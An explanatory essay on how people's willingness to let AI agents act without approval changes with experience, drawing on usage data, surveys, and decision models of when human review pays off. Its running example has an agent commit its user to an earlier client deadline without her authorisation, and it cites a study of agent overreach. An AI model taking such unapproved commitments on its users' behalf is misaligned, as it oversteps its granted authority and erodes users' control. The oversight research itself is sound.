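# How Preferences About Delegating to AI Agents Change With Experience

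## What it means to want an agent to act on its own

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. An agent can send a customer a reply that a chatbot could only suggest. This definition follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers how people use the company's Claude models and its coding agent, Claude Code.

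Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before asking, and that decision tends to change over time. Anthropic found that Claude Code users let more actions run without approving them as they gain experience. A bad surprise can make a user allow less again. These changes are easy to observe but hard to explain because several different changes in a person produce them.

Maya, an invented user, runs a small business and writes some of its software. She has just given one agent access to both her email and her code. In the first week, she approves every email before the agent sends it and every command before it runs. After six months, the agent edits files, runs tests and answers people in her address book without asking, and she reviews the results in the evening. Then it replies to a client and agrees to bring a deadline forward by a week. The email is polite and the new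 date is feasible, but Maya is annoyed because she had not approved the change.

### Ways to supervise an agent

The most direct method is to approve each action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user what it is about to do. The user can say yes or no, or often choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing the action in future. Other rules deny an action or make the agent ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. If Maya's agent worked the same way, a rule against deleting email would hold even if another rule let the agent delete newsletters.

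Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without the user approving each action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a variant of this setting, a second model instead of the user reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request or appear to stem from hostile text the agent has read.

A user can interrupt an agent while it works, or let it finish and review the result. Reviewing afterwards suits code, because the user can usually undo a bad edit, but it helps little with an email that a client has already read.

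People mix these methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, describes them setting limits in advance, monitoring the agent as it runs and reviewing its work later. How closely they check depends on trust, time pressure and what is at stake. People who are careful with one method are not always careful with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports on 202 developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily produce that difference in a sample of this size.

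Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arrange the possibilities on a five-level scale, named after the role that the user plays:

1. An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point.
3. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work.
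4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
5. An observer can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before every step. Anthropic concludes from usage data, however, that how independently an agent works in practice depends on the model's behaviour and the user's habits as well as the product's design. The same user can also work at different levels for different tasks. Maya is a collaborator when she plans new features with her agent, and an approver for her email, which she hears about only when something needs her sign-off.

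### A separate preference for each kind of action

A delegation preference is how much a person wants an agent to do without asking, for a given kind of action. It differs from a preference about results. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, separates how well a product fits the user's tastes from the furthest step the agent may appropriately take without asking. It defines three levels for that step: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. For example, a jacket might suit Maya perfectly, but she might still want to make the purchase herself.

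The restriction to a kind of action matters because the same person wants very different things from the same agent on different tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The students were happy to let it search a folder for a payment deadline. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, their trust fell to its lowest point (3.10 out of 5) and their wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in carried higher stakes but drew no such reaction. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people are more reluctant to delegate when an action is both irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but in the assignment task the agent only checked files and submitted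 nothing, so the students may have been reacting to whether the agent acted or only advised.

Even "travel" or "finance" can be too broad a category. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by telling it which personal data it could share. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% about finance. But within travel, the figure was 43.9% for the calendar and 17.8% for cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch files such as passport scans.

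### What users say, what they set and what they do

Each delegation preference takes three forms. The stated preference is what the user says she wants, the set preference is what her permission settings allow, and the enacted preference is what she approves or stops in practice.

Maya's preferences differ across the three forms. She says she wants to see every email before it goes out. Her settings let the agent answer anyone in her address book without asking, because she once clicked "don't ask again" on a busy morning. The agent still asks before emailing strangers, but she approves every draft without opening it, so in practice she checks nothing. The email about the deadline went to a client in her address book.

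Telling the agent what she wants might not have closed the gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions in Claude Code shape what the agent tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

People's permission settings can differ greatly from how they behave. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first wrote standing rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they seem to have strongly wanted control. Yet 148 overreaching actions went through in that group, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The group blocked less overreach than people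 who had no rules and reviewed each action individually. Participants had nothing of their own at risk, so people may take more care with their real inboxes.

Behaviour can be slightly better evidence of what a person wants than what they say, but it isn't necessarily their true preference. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares an AI given a person's past choices between lotteries with another given the same person's written instructions. The first predicted 74% of later choices and the second 71%, though the instructions gave better predictions for about a quarter of the participants. People choosing between lotteries for money also presumably look at the options, so Maya's clicks on drafts she hadn't opened are weaker evidence of what she wants. Her informed preference, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through,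 could differ from all three forms.

### Four causes, one usage log

Drift is any change over time, good or bad, in a person's delegation preference or in the behaviour taken as evidence of it. The behaviour recorded in a usage log depends at least on what the user believes about the agent, how much she values good results and her own control, how much attention she can spare, and the default setting. A change in any of these can look the same in the log.

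Economists know a version of this problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. A toy calculation shows how it works for Maya. Suppose that she checks an email before it goes out whenever

$$pL + v > c$$

where $p$ is her estimate of the chance that the draft is bad, $L$ is what a bad email would cost her, $v$ is what having the final say is worth to her in itself, and $c$ is the cost of the attention that checking takes. Count everything in seconds of her time, and assume that checking catches every bad draft. In her first week she thinks one draft in ten is bad, a bad one would cost her ten minutes, the final say is worth 15 seconds and checking costs 30. The left side comes to 60 + 15 = 75, so she checks.

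Six months later she has stopped checking the drafts, and the log would look the same under each of three explanations. She may now think that only one draft in a hundred is bad, which lowers the left side to 21. Perhaps she still expects one in ten to be bad but minds an awkward email much less, so she puts the damage at two minutes and the final say at five seconds, which lowers the left side to 17. Or her beliefs and values may not have changed, but she is so overloaded that the burden of checking is now equivalent to 90 seconds.

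The default setting can produce that log even if $p$, $L$, $v$ and $c$ stay the same. When Anthropic collected its usage data, Claude Code asked before each action unless the user changed the setting, and the company noted that part of the rise in auto-approval might just be people configuring the product to suit them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests for permission start approving them carelessly. The default has since changed, and interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now generally start in auto mode unless the user or her organisation has chosen otherwise. Anthropic shows a notice the first time this happens, but someone who never opened the settings has still gone from approving actions to not approving them without deciding to. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*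 (2026), an audit of 30 AI products, concludes that users often cannot tell what a control does by default.

A default may also change what people want once they get used to it. Any such effect of an agent or product on what its user wants is influence. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses the user's judgement, for example through concealment or by exploiting fatigue.

### What each cause predicts about Maya

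If Maya has learned how reliable her agent is, the permissions she gives it should depend on its record with each kind of action. She would relax her rules for tests after hundreds of good runs, but hardly at all for invoices, which it has handled twice. If she switched to an unfamiliar agent, she would go back to checking. After the deadline email, she would tighten the rules for clients, keep the rules for code the same, and relax the client rules again if the next few months went well.

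Fading attention is much less selective. She would approve everything faster, including risky actions, and by evening she could not say what she had approved. If the cause is workload, she should start checking again during a quiet week. A quiet week might not help if the cause is habituation, in which a person responds less to a repeated prompt whether or not it has become less important. The email would shock her into reading every request for a few days, and then she would drift back to quick approvals without having learned anything new about the agent.

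If Maya has instead come to see correspondence as a chore, she would hand it to any competent assistant, human or software, and would say so when rested and fully aware of the error rate. A change in values can also make her less willing to delegate. She minds the deadline email even though the date works. This is delegation regret, which is dissatisfaction because the agent did something she would not have authorised, even if it did it well. If she objects to losing the decision, a lower error rate will not remove her dissatisfaction.

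A changed default would show up as a jump in many users' logs on the day of an update, and Maya could not remember deciding anything. The email might lead her to open the settings page for the first time. Once she had chosen a setting herself, later changes to the default should affect her much less.

### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent picture of stated preferences. It reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

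Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest average ratings, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest by a clear margin (1.51). Work, physical health and creative tasks all averaged just below 2. Across all ratings, 15.0% were for delegating the entire task and 16.0% were for delegating none of it. In some areas, people were split in a way the average doesn't show. In personal finance, for example, 17.0% wanted to hand over everything and 18.7% wanted to hand over nothing.

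Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held equal, one more point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 more points of desired automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it, while privacy concern made no measurable difference once the model included the other factors. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of that task (0.16 points). Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it is unclear whether using AI made people want more automation or whether people who already wanted it were more likely to try AI. Of the four causes, Wheeler and colleagues measured only beliefs and values, since their respondents faced no repeated prompts that could wear down their attention and no default setting they could leave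 unchanged.

The high score for communication does not necessarily conflict with the students' strong desire to approve an email. The communication tasks included drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations, and respondents were asked how much of the work the AI should do, not whether it should ask before acting. Someone can want the AI to write the whole email and still want to press send. In their written answers, many respondents described such an arrangement, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". It is unclear how common this preference is. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review or final say for the human, but respondents were not asked about that directly.

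The respondents were also an unusually willing group, with 61.9% holding a positive view of AI and 88.2% calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. More importantly, they were rating imagined agents. Wheeler and colleagues warn that stated preferences may change when people experience agents' real errors and benefits and the effort of interacting with them, and call for studies that follow users over time.

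## How the autonomy users grant changes with experience

### From the first session to the 750th

The most direct evidence that people delegate more over time comes from Claude Code's usage records. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared the behaviour of users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 at different numbers of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

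More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. They interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a sign that they stop supervising. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

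The switch to auto-approve probably can't account for the whole rise. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approve is on. Let $m$ be the percentage of turns that users interrupt in manual sessions and $a$ the percentage in auto-approved ones. If both kinds of session have equally many turns, the figures imply

$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5, \qquad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9,$$

so $m = 1$ and $a = 21$. Users would have to interrupt one auto-approved turn in five. That looks too high. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions with coding agents, found interruptions in only 4.5% of turns overall. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more within the same kind of session too. Anthropic offers two possible reasons: they may have better instincts for when to step in, or they may bring the agent harder tasks.

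Users who interrupt an agent are watching it, but they aren't always checking its judgement. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. Users who turn on auto-approve still get questions, because Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

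Turn length is a second measure of autonomy, and by this measure typical use hardly changed. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that this rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. That is a fair point about the longest turns, but we can infer little from it about ordinary users. The flat median is also hard to interpret, because beginners were joining quickly and may have offset longer turns among those who stayed.

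Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop and the higher interruption rate among experienced outside users can both hold, because the staff figures track a group over time as the agent improved, while the outside figures compare users with different levels of experience. If better models lead to fewer interventions, they are unlikely to be the reason experienced outside users interrupt more.

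### Permissions that users leave in place

Users' settings had also become permissive by mid-2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Some rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run anything through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same permission. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

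That growth is weaker evidence of changing preferences than it looks. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so a user who clicks once out of impatience is counted for months. If every user does this occasionally, as Maya did with her address book, the share with a permissive rule will rise even though nobody's general preferences have changed. The same is true of the 62% of users who had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic also published these figures to justify a new default, and it had an interest in showing that users were already avoiding manual approval.

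The 25% does not extend the February curve either, because it averages over new and experienced users and reflects only the autonomy granted at the start of a session, which the user may have changed soon after.

### Other coding agents

OpenAI's data on Codex, its rival to Claude Code, show people handing over much larger pieces of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

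A measure based on "at least one" request also goes up when people send more requests. But if the mix of requests had stayed the same, and all users sent equally many, each would have needed to send about 14 times as many to move the share from 2.1% to 25.6%. That is a large increase for five months, so the tasks probably did get bigger. It's unclear whether this reflects experience, because Johnston and colleagues sorted the data by calendar month and not by how long each person had used Codex. They mention both better models and more practised users as possible reasons. Task size also isn't the same as permission, since Maya could give her agent a full day's work and still approve every command.

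Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from eight coding agents, although about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. The participants were open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and their number was growing fast, so the later sessions did not necessarily come from the same people as the earlier ones.

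One of their findings bears directly on Anthropic's reading. Users pushed back in writing, by correcting or rejecting work or reporting a failure, in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. So most supervision in these sessions happened after the agent had stopped. A log of approvals and interruptions records none of this later supervision, and a user who auto-approves everything may still be strict about results.

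Survey evidence also supports the idea that experienced users keep supervising. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) compared people with different amounts of experience in "vibe coding", where an AI writes most of the code from a person's instructions. The more experienced users relied on the tool less passively and went back and forth with it more, but planned and verified about as much as the less experienced ones. However, people tend to overstate how much they check.

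### Outside programming

There is less evidence on other kinds of work, and some of it shows the opposite pattern. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared users of the chat service Claude.ai who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. They did so in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users, according to the website OwnYourAI, which reproduces the figures. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users would automate more, and acknowledged that this result counts against the idea.

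Most of these conversations don't involve an agent that acts, so the finding doesn't refute the Claude Code curve. It may even be a by-product of the same trend. Anthropic reports that coding work has been moving from the chat service to more automated channels. If experienced users move the jobs they want to delegate to an agent, their remaining conversations in the chat service will be the ones where they want to stay involved. Still, we can't assume that experience makes people hand over more in every product.

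*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small laboratory study, is the closest match to Maya's email. It tested an agent, built for the study, that organises university seminars by emailing speakers, following up and settling dates. Ten people from one university, aged 21 to 30 and all daily users of generative AI, scheduled seminars with simulated speakers in two sessions on consecutive days. They rated their comfort with delegating on a seven-point scale before the first session and after each one.

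Comfort with letting the agent draft emails started high, at around 5.7, and rose to nearly 6.8. Comfort with letting it both draft and send them rose from roughly 3 to 4.3, just above the midpoint of the scale. The gain was strong for first invitations and modest for follow-ups and confirmations. Long and colleagues found no significant change in comfort with clarification emails sent without the user's confirmation. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan. The agent has to notice that something is unclear, decide what is missing and work out how to ask.

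The email that annoyed Maya fits this pattern. Her agent had handled routine replies well, but a change of deadline required judgement that no earlier reply had tested. If the pattern is general, delegation should grow faster for messages that follow a template than for those that deal with surprises, even when both go to the same client.

The study is too small to support that conclusion on its own. With ten participants, a moderate rise in comfort could easily fail to reach significance, and separate tests for each type of email don't establish that clarification emails differed from the rest. The study also had no comparison group. The agent kept each participant's rules and edits from the first day, so it suited them better when they rated it again on the second. They may have felt no more comfortable with an agent that had stayed the same. Long and colleagues also ran three deployments,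 lasting between 4 and 12 days, in which two organisers used the system to email real speakers. Both organisers kept the right to approve every action, so the deployments did not test whether people would let the agent send real emails without approval.

### Why the curve could rise without anyone changing

All of these records compare groups, and a group's makeup can change even when no individual's behavior does. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them auto-approve everything from the first day while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay for 750 sessions but 50 of the other 80 quit, 20 of the 50 remaining users auto-approve. The rate has risen from 20% to 40%, as in Anthropic's data, without anyone changing their mind.

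Dropout on that scale is plausible, since people who find approval tedious or don't trust the agent have good reason to leave. The bias could also run the other way, if the users who quit are those who auto-approved and had a bad surprise. In either case, who stays matters because people differ so much to begin with. The developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* differed far more from one another in the autonomy they gave their agents than any one of them did between activities.

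Anthropic's way of counting experience makes this worse. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, 152 days after the earliest sign-up date it included. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keen on auto-approve from the start. Causation may also run the other way, because people who don't have to approve each action can run more sessions and so reach 750 sooner.

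Later cohorts and better models are harder to separate from experience. Let $e$ be the number of months since a user signed up, $s$ the month of sign-up and $t$ the current month, so that $e = t - s$. If the auto-approve rate depends on all three in a straight-line way, then for any number $k$

$$\beta e + \gamma t + \delta s = (\beta + k)e + (\gamma - k)t + (\delta + k)s.$$

Two explanations would produce exactly the same records, so the data can't be used to tell which is correct. In the first, each month of experience adds five points to the rate. In the second, experience has no effect, but better models add five points every month for everyone, and each month's new users start out five points less willing than the last. Anthropic reduced the problem by including only people who joined within a five-month period, but new models came out during those months, and the number of Claude Code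 users doubled between January and mid-February.

The work changed too. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. In the same report, a typical prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12, or 140% more. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the model and the user's occupation, the difference was 9% for each step on its five-level expertise scale, or about 41% from bottom to top. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with an agent, but a similar adjustment could flatten the auto-approve curve considerably.

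Harder tasks are an especially serious alternative explanation for why experienced users interrupt more. Anthropic found that users overall interrupt more on complex tasks, and it says the rise may partly reflect experienced users taking on more challenging work. It did not report interruptions by experience and complexity together, which would have tested this. Long tasks also make step-by-step approval impractical, so a user might switch to auto-approve for a job with 300 steps and still want to approve every step of a short one.

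Finally, the old default of manual approval may account for part of the rise. A user who wanted auto-approve from the first day but took three weeks to find the setting would add to the rise even though her preference never changed. The default changed in August 2026, so later records can't simply be added to the old curve.

### Studies that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could settle whether dropouts explain the rise by taking only the users who reached 750 sessions and checking how often they auto-approved in their first 50. If they did so in about 40% of those early sessions, they hardly changed. If they did so in about 20%, they came to delegate more, and people leaving the sample can't explain the rise.

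Some related studies compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) matched the answers of 94 developers across two surveys and found that their experience of their work tended to get worse, though the comparison did not concern permissions. But following the same people is not enough to isolate the effect of experience, because the models improve and people's work changes over the same period.

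Random start dates would solve this. Suppose a company has a waiting list for a new agent and draws lots, so that half the applicants start in January and half in April. In June, researchers ask everyone to do the same tasks with the same model and the same default setting, and record which actions they want to approve. Both groups applied at the same time and have seen the same model releases, so on average they differ only in their experience with the agent. The researchers would have to include people who had quit, or the original bias would return. The tasks should include email as well as code, and the emails should go to real recipients, since people may be more relaxed about sending messages to simulated ones.

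A second lottery could measure the effect of the default. Half of the users in each group would begin with manual approval and half with auto-approve, and all could change the setting whenever they liked. If the two halves end up with similar settings after a few months, people are moving to the settings they want. If their settings still differ, the default is either keeping people from switching or shaping what they want, and interviews could help tell which.

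Neither lottery would show why experience makes a difference. To find out whether someone like Maya has come to trust her agent or has stopped reading its requests, researchers would also need to ask how often she expects it to be wrong and test whether she notices its mistakes.

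## Learning how reliable the agent is

A user can let an agent do more even if what she cares about hasn't changed. Maya may mind a bad email as much as ever and still have good reason to stop reading the agent's drafts, because she has read hundreds and knows how rarely they go wrong.

### When checking stops being worth it

Maya's earlier rule was to check whenever $pL + v > c$, which assumed that she catches every failure. To isolate the effect of learning, leave out $v$, the value to her of having the final say, and let $k$ be the chance that her review catches a failure, meaning an action that she would have stopped or changed. Without review, she expects to lose $pL$ per action, the chance of a failure times what it costs her. With review, she pays the cost of checking, $c$, every time and still loses $L$ whenever a failure gets past her, which happens with probability $p(1-k)$. Skipping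 review is cheaper when

$$pL < c + p(1-k)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \times k \times L < c.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the loss that a review prevents on average. A review prevents less when the catch rate is lower, so the worse Maya is at spotting failures, the sooner she should stop looking for them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the error rate that remains after review. If 1% of items are still wrong after a person has checked them, then checking software that errs 1% of the time takes effort without reducing errors. Real reviewers miss a lot, as Yan's participants did when they approved most of the overreach that got through.

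Users can also shorten a review instead of skipping it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search that takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find an error if there is one. If the error rate is $p$, and checking is worth the time only when $p$ is above $p^*$, the optimal checking time is $\kappa \ln(p/p^*)$. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore cuts checking time by about $2.3\kappa$, as long as checking is still worth the time at the lower rate. If Maya needs 20 seconds on average to find a fault in a draft, she should spend 46 seconds less on each one once the agent is ten times as reliable. So a log in which she approves drafts faster and faster could come from a well-informed user as easily as from a careless one.

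### Maya's first 200 actions

To work out how much experience Maya needs, we can describe her uncertainty about $p$ with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about an unknown rate. A Beta($a$, $b$) belief has a mean of $a/(a+b)$. Each failure she sees adds one to $a$, and each clean action adds one to $b$. She starts with Beta(1, 49), so she expects 2% of actions to fail. After $n$ clean actions in a row, her estimate of $p$ is $1/(50+n)$.

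Suppose reviewing an action costs her 20 cents, a failure costs 50 dollars, and she catches every failure. Review stops being worth it once her estimate of the failure rate falls to 0.20/50 = 0.4%, or one in 250. That happens when $50 + n = 250$, after 200 actions without a failure. At 20 emails a day, this takes ten working days. If one action failed along the way, she would not stop reviewing until she had seen 450 actions in total.

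The number of clean actions she needs also depends heavily on how firmly she holds her first belief. Beta(0.1, 4.9) and Beta(10, 490) also have a mean of 2%, but the first describes someone with hardly any opinion and the second someone who is fairly sure. They would need 20 and 2,000 clean actions respectively. Two users with the same values, agent and average expectation could thus differ a hundredfold in how much experience they need before they turn on auto-approve. This could also explain the gradual rise in Anthropic's auto-approve curve. If each user follows a threshold rule, she switches suddenly, but the curve looks smooth because people switch at different times.

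Two hundred actions are too few for a cautious user. At that point Maya should still see a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 0.4%. She stops anyway because the rule depends only on the average loss. Someone who wants to be 95% sure needs about $3/p^*$ clean actions, as Lijo points out, or about 750 in this case. The rule also doesn't account for what Maya learns by reviewing. Once she stops, she finds out only about failures that surface without review, for example when a client complains.

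Occasional spot checks would keep her record up to date. They also make sense when errors build on each other, as when an agent writes new code on top of its own unnoticed bug. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this case by letting the expected harm of an unreviewed action, $h$, grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If $h$ is less than $c$ and $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is

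$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

whenever that is below 1. With $h$ at 30% of the cost of review and $\beta = 1.5$, the user should still review about a fifth of the actions. If errors did not spread, she should review none.

A clean record is also weak evidence if the checks behind it would miss failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not expose the fault. If Maya catches only half of the failures and never hears about the rest, 200 apparently clean actions should lower her estimate of the failure rate to about 0.7%, not the 0.4% that would be right if she caught them all. Overestimating an agent's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks an agent is ten times as reliable as it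 is loses $6.7\kappa$ minutes per task, including the loss from extra errors, provided that she still checks a little. Someone who underestimates it by the same factor loses $1.4\kappa$ minutes.

### Rare and severe failures

If a failure instead costs 50,000 dollars, perhaps because the agent pays a fraudulent invoice or deletes a client's database, the threshold falls to one in 250,000. Maya then needs about 250,000 clean actions to reach it, which would take 50 years at 20 actions a day and 250 working days a year. To be 95% sure, she would need about 750,000.

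An estimate of 2% may be too high for a disaster of that size, so suppose Maya starts with one in a million. Her estimate is already below the threshold on the first day, and 200 clean actions barely change it. Skipping review may be reasonable, but she would be relying on whatever persuaded her of the initial estimate, not on her experience with the agent. Experience can justify autonomy when the concern is frequent small errors, but it provides little evidence about rare severe ones.

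A developer can reach the 250,000 clean actions by pooling the records of 10,000 users with 25 each. That helps Maya only if their work resembles hers and somebody would have noticed the failures. Even large records leave many types of failure undiscovered. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help sort the failures in about 5,000 of Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions into 538 types, then drew repeatedly from those sessions. The chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. A coarser list of types would have made new ones rarer. But Li and colleagues also point out that, whatever list is used, sampling can't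 bound the expected harm from an event if there is no ceiling on the harm it could do, because the event may be too unlikely to show up in any sample.

A more practical option for Maya is to reduce $L$. If she blocks the agent from payments and keeps backups it can't access, so that the worst remaining failure costs 50 dollars, she again needs 200 clean actions.

### How fast people learn

These calculations describe an ideal learner. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied real people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging grammar, planning a day of travel and answering questions about images. Each person did ten trials per task. In each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next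 time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images, and varied the order of the tasks.

The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would produce. To estimate how firmly participants held their first beliefs, they had asked them at the start of each task how one right or one wrong answer would change their expectations. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. These beliefs also predicted delegation. With self-confidence held equal, ten more points of belief in the AI's accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 100) went with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. Ten more points of confidence in their own ability went with about 14% lower odds.

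Learning at half the ideal rate could mean that each clean action counts as half an observation, in which case Maya needs 400 clean actions instead of 200. It could also mean that each change in her belief is half as large as Bayes' rule would make it from her current belief, in which case she needs about 1,200. Ten trials per task are too few to show which version fits people better over hundreds of actions.

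The average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule would suggest. Participants were more likely to change their reports when the result was further from what they had expected. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged report doesn't prove that the participant learned nothing, since people may round their answers or not bother to report a small shift.

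When Maya already expects an agent to succeed 98% of the time, another success hardly surprises her, so her belief might not move for weeks. The agent actually succeeds 99.6% of the time, but that difference is less than two points on the participants' scale, and none of the participants worked with an AI nearly that reliable. The half rate is therefore weak evidence about how long people take to recognise that a good agent is a very good one.

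### From trust to delegation

Learning changes how people use an agent only if they act on what they believe. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, studied this link between belief and use in 392 trials with 56 people from an Italian technical university, most of them in computer science. Each person answered seven questions about short videos and, after each question, inspected an answer that the website attributed to an AI. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

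When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a more permissive option were about 15 times as high. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7 to 31. Participants rated their trust and chose an option one after the other, which may have strengthened the link, and their choice had no consequences.

Even so, they chose verification in 58.7% of trials and full delegation in only 12.2%. When trust was high (3 or 4), they still wanted to verify or reject the AI's work 79.3% of the time. The threshold rule can explain this. Maya could reasonably say she trusts an agent that succeeds 98% of the time, but she should still check its work if a failure costs 50 dollars. Her trust roughly reflects what she thinks $p$ is, while her decision also depends on $L$, $k$ and $c$.

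Trust did not explain all of the change in participants' choices over the session. Adjusted for trust, the odds of a more permissive choice rose by about 22% with each further video, while trust itself showed no such trend. Participants may have grown comfortable with the procedure or become tired, and Chiatti and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations with their design. If the pattern is real, repetition can increase delegation even when people don't report trusting the system more.

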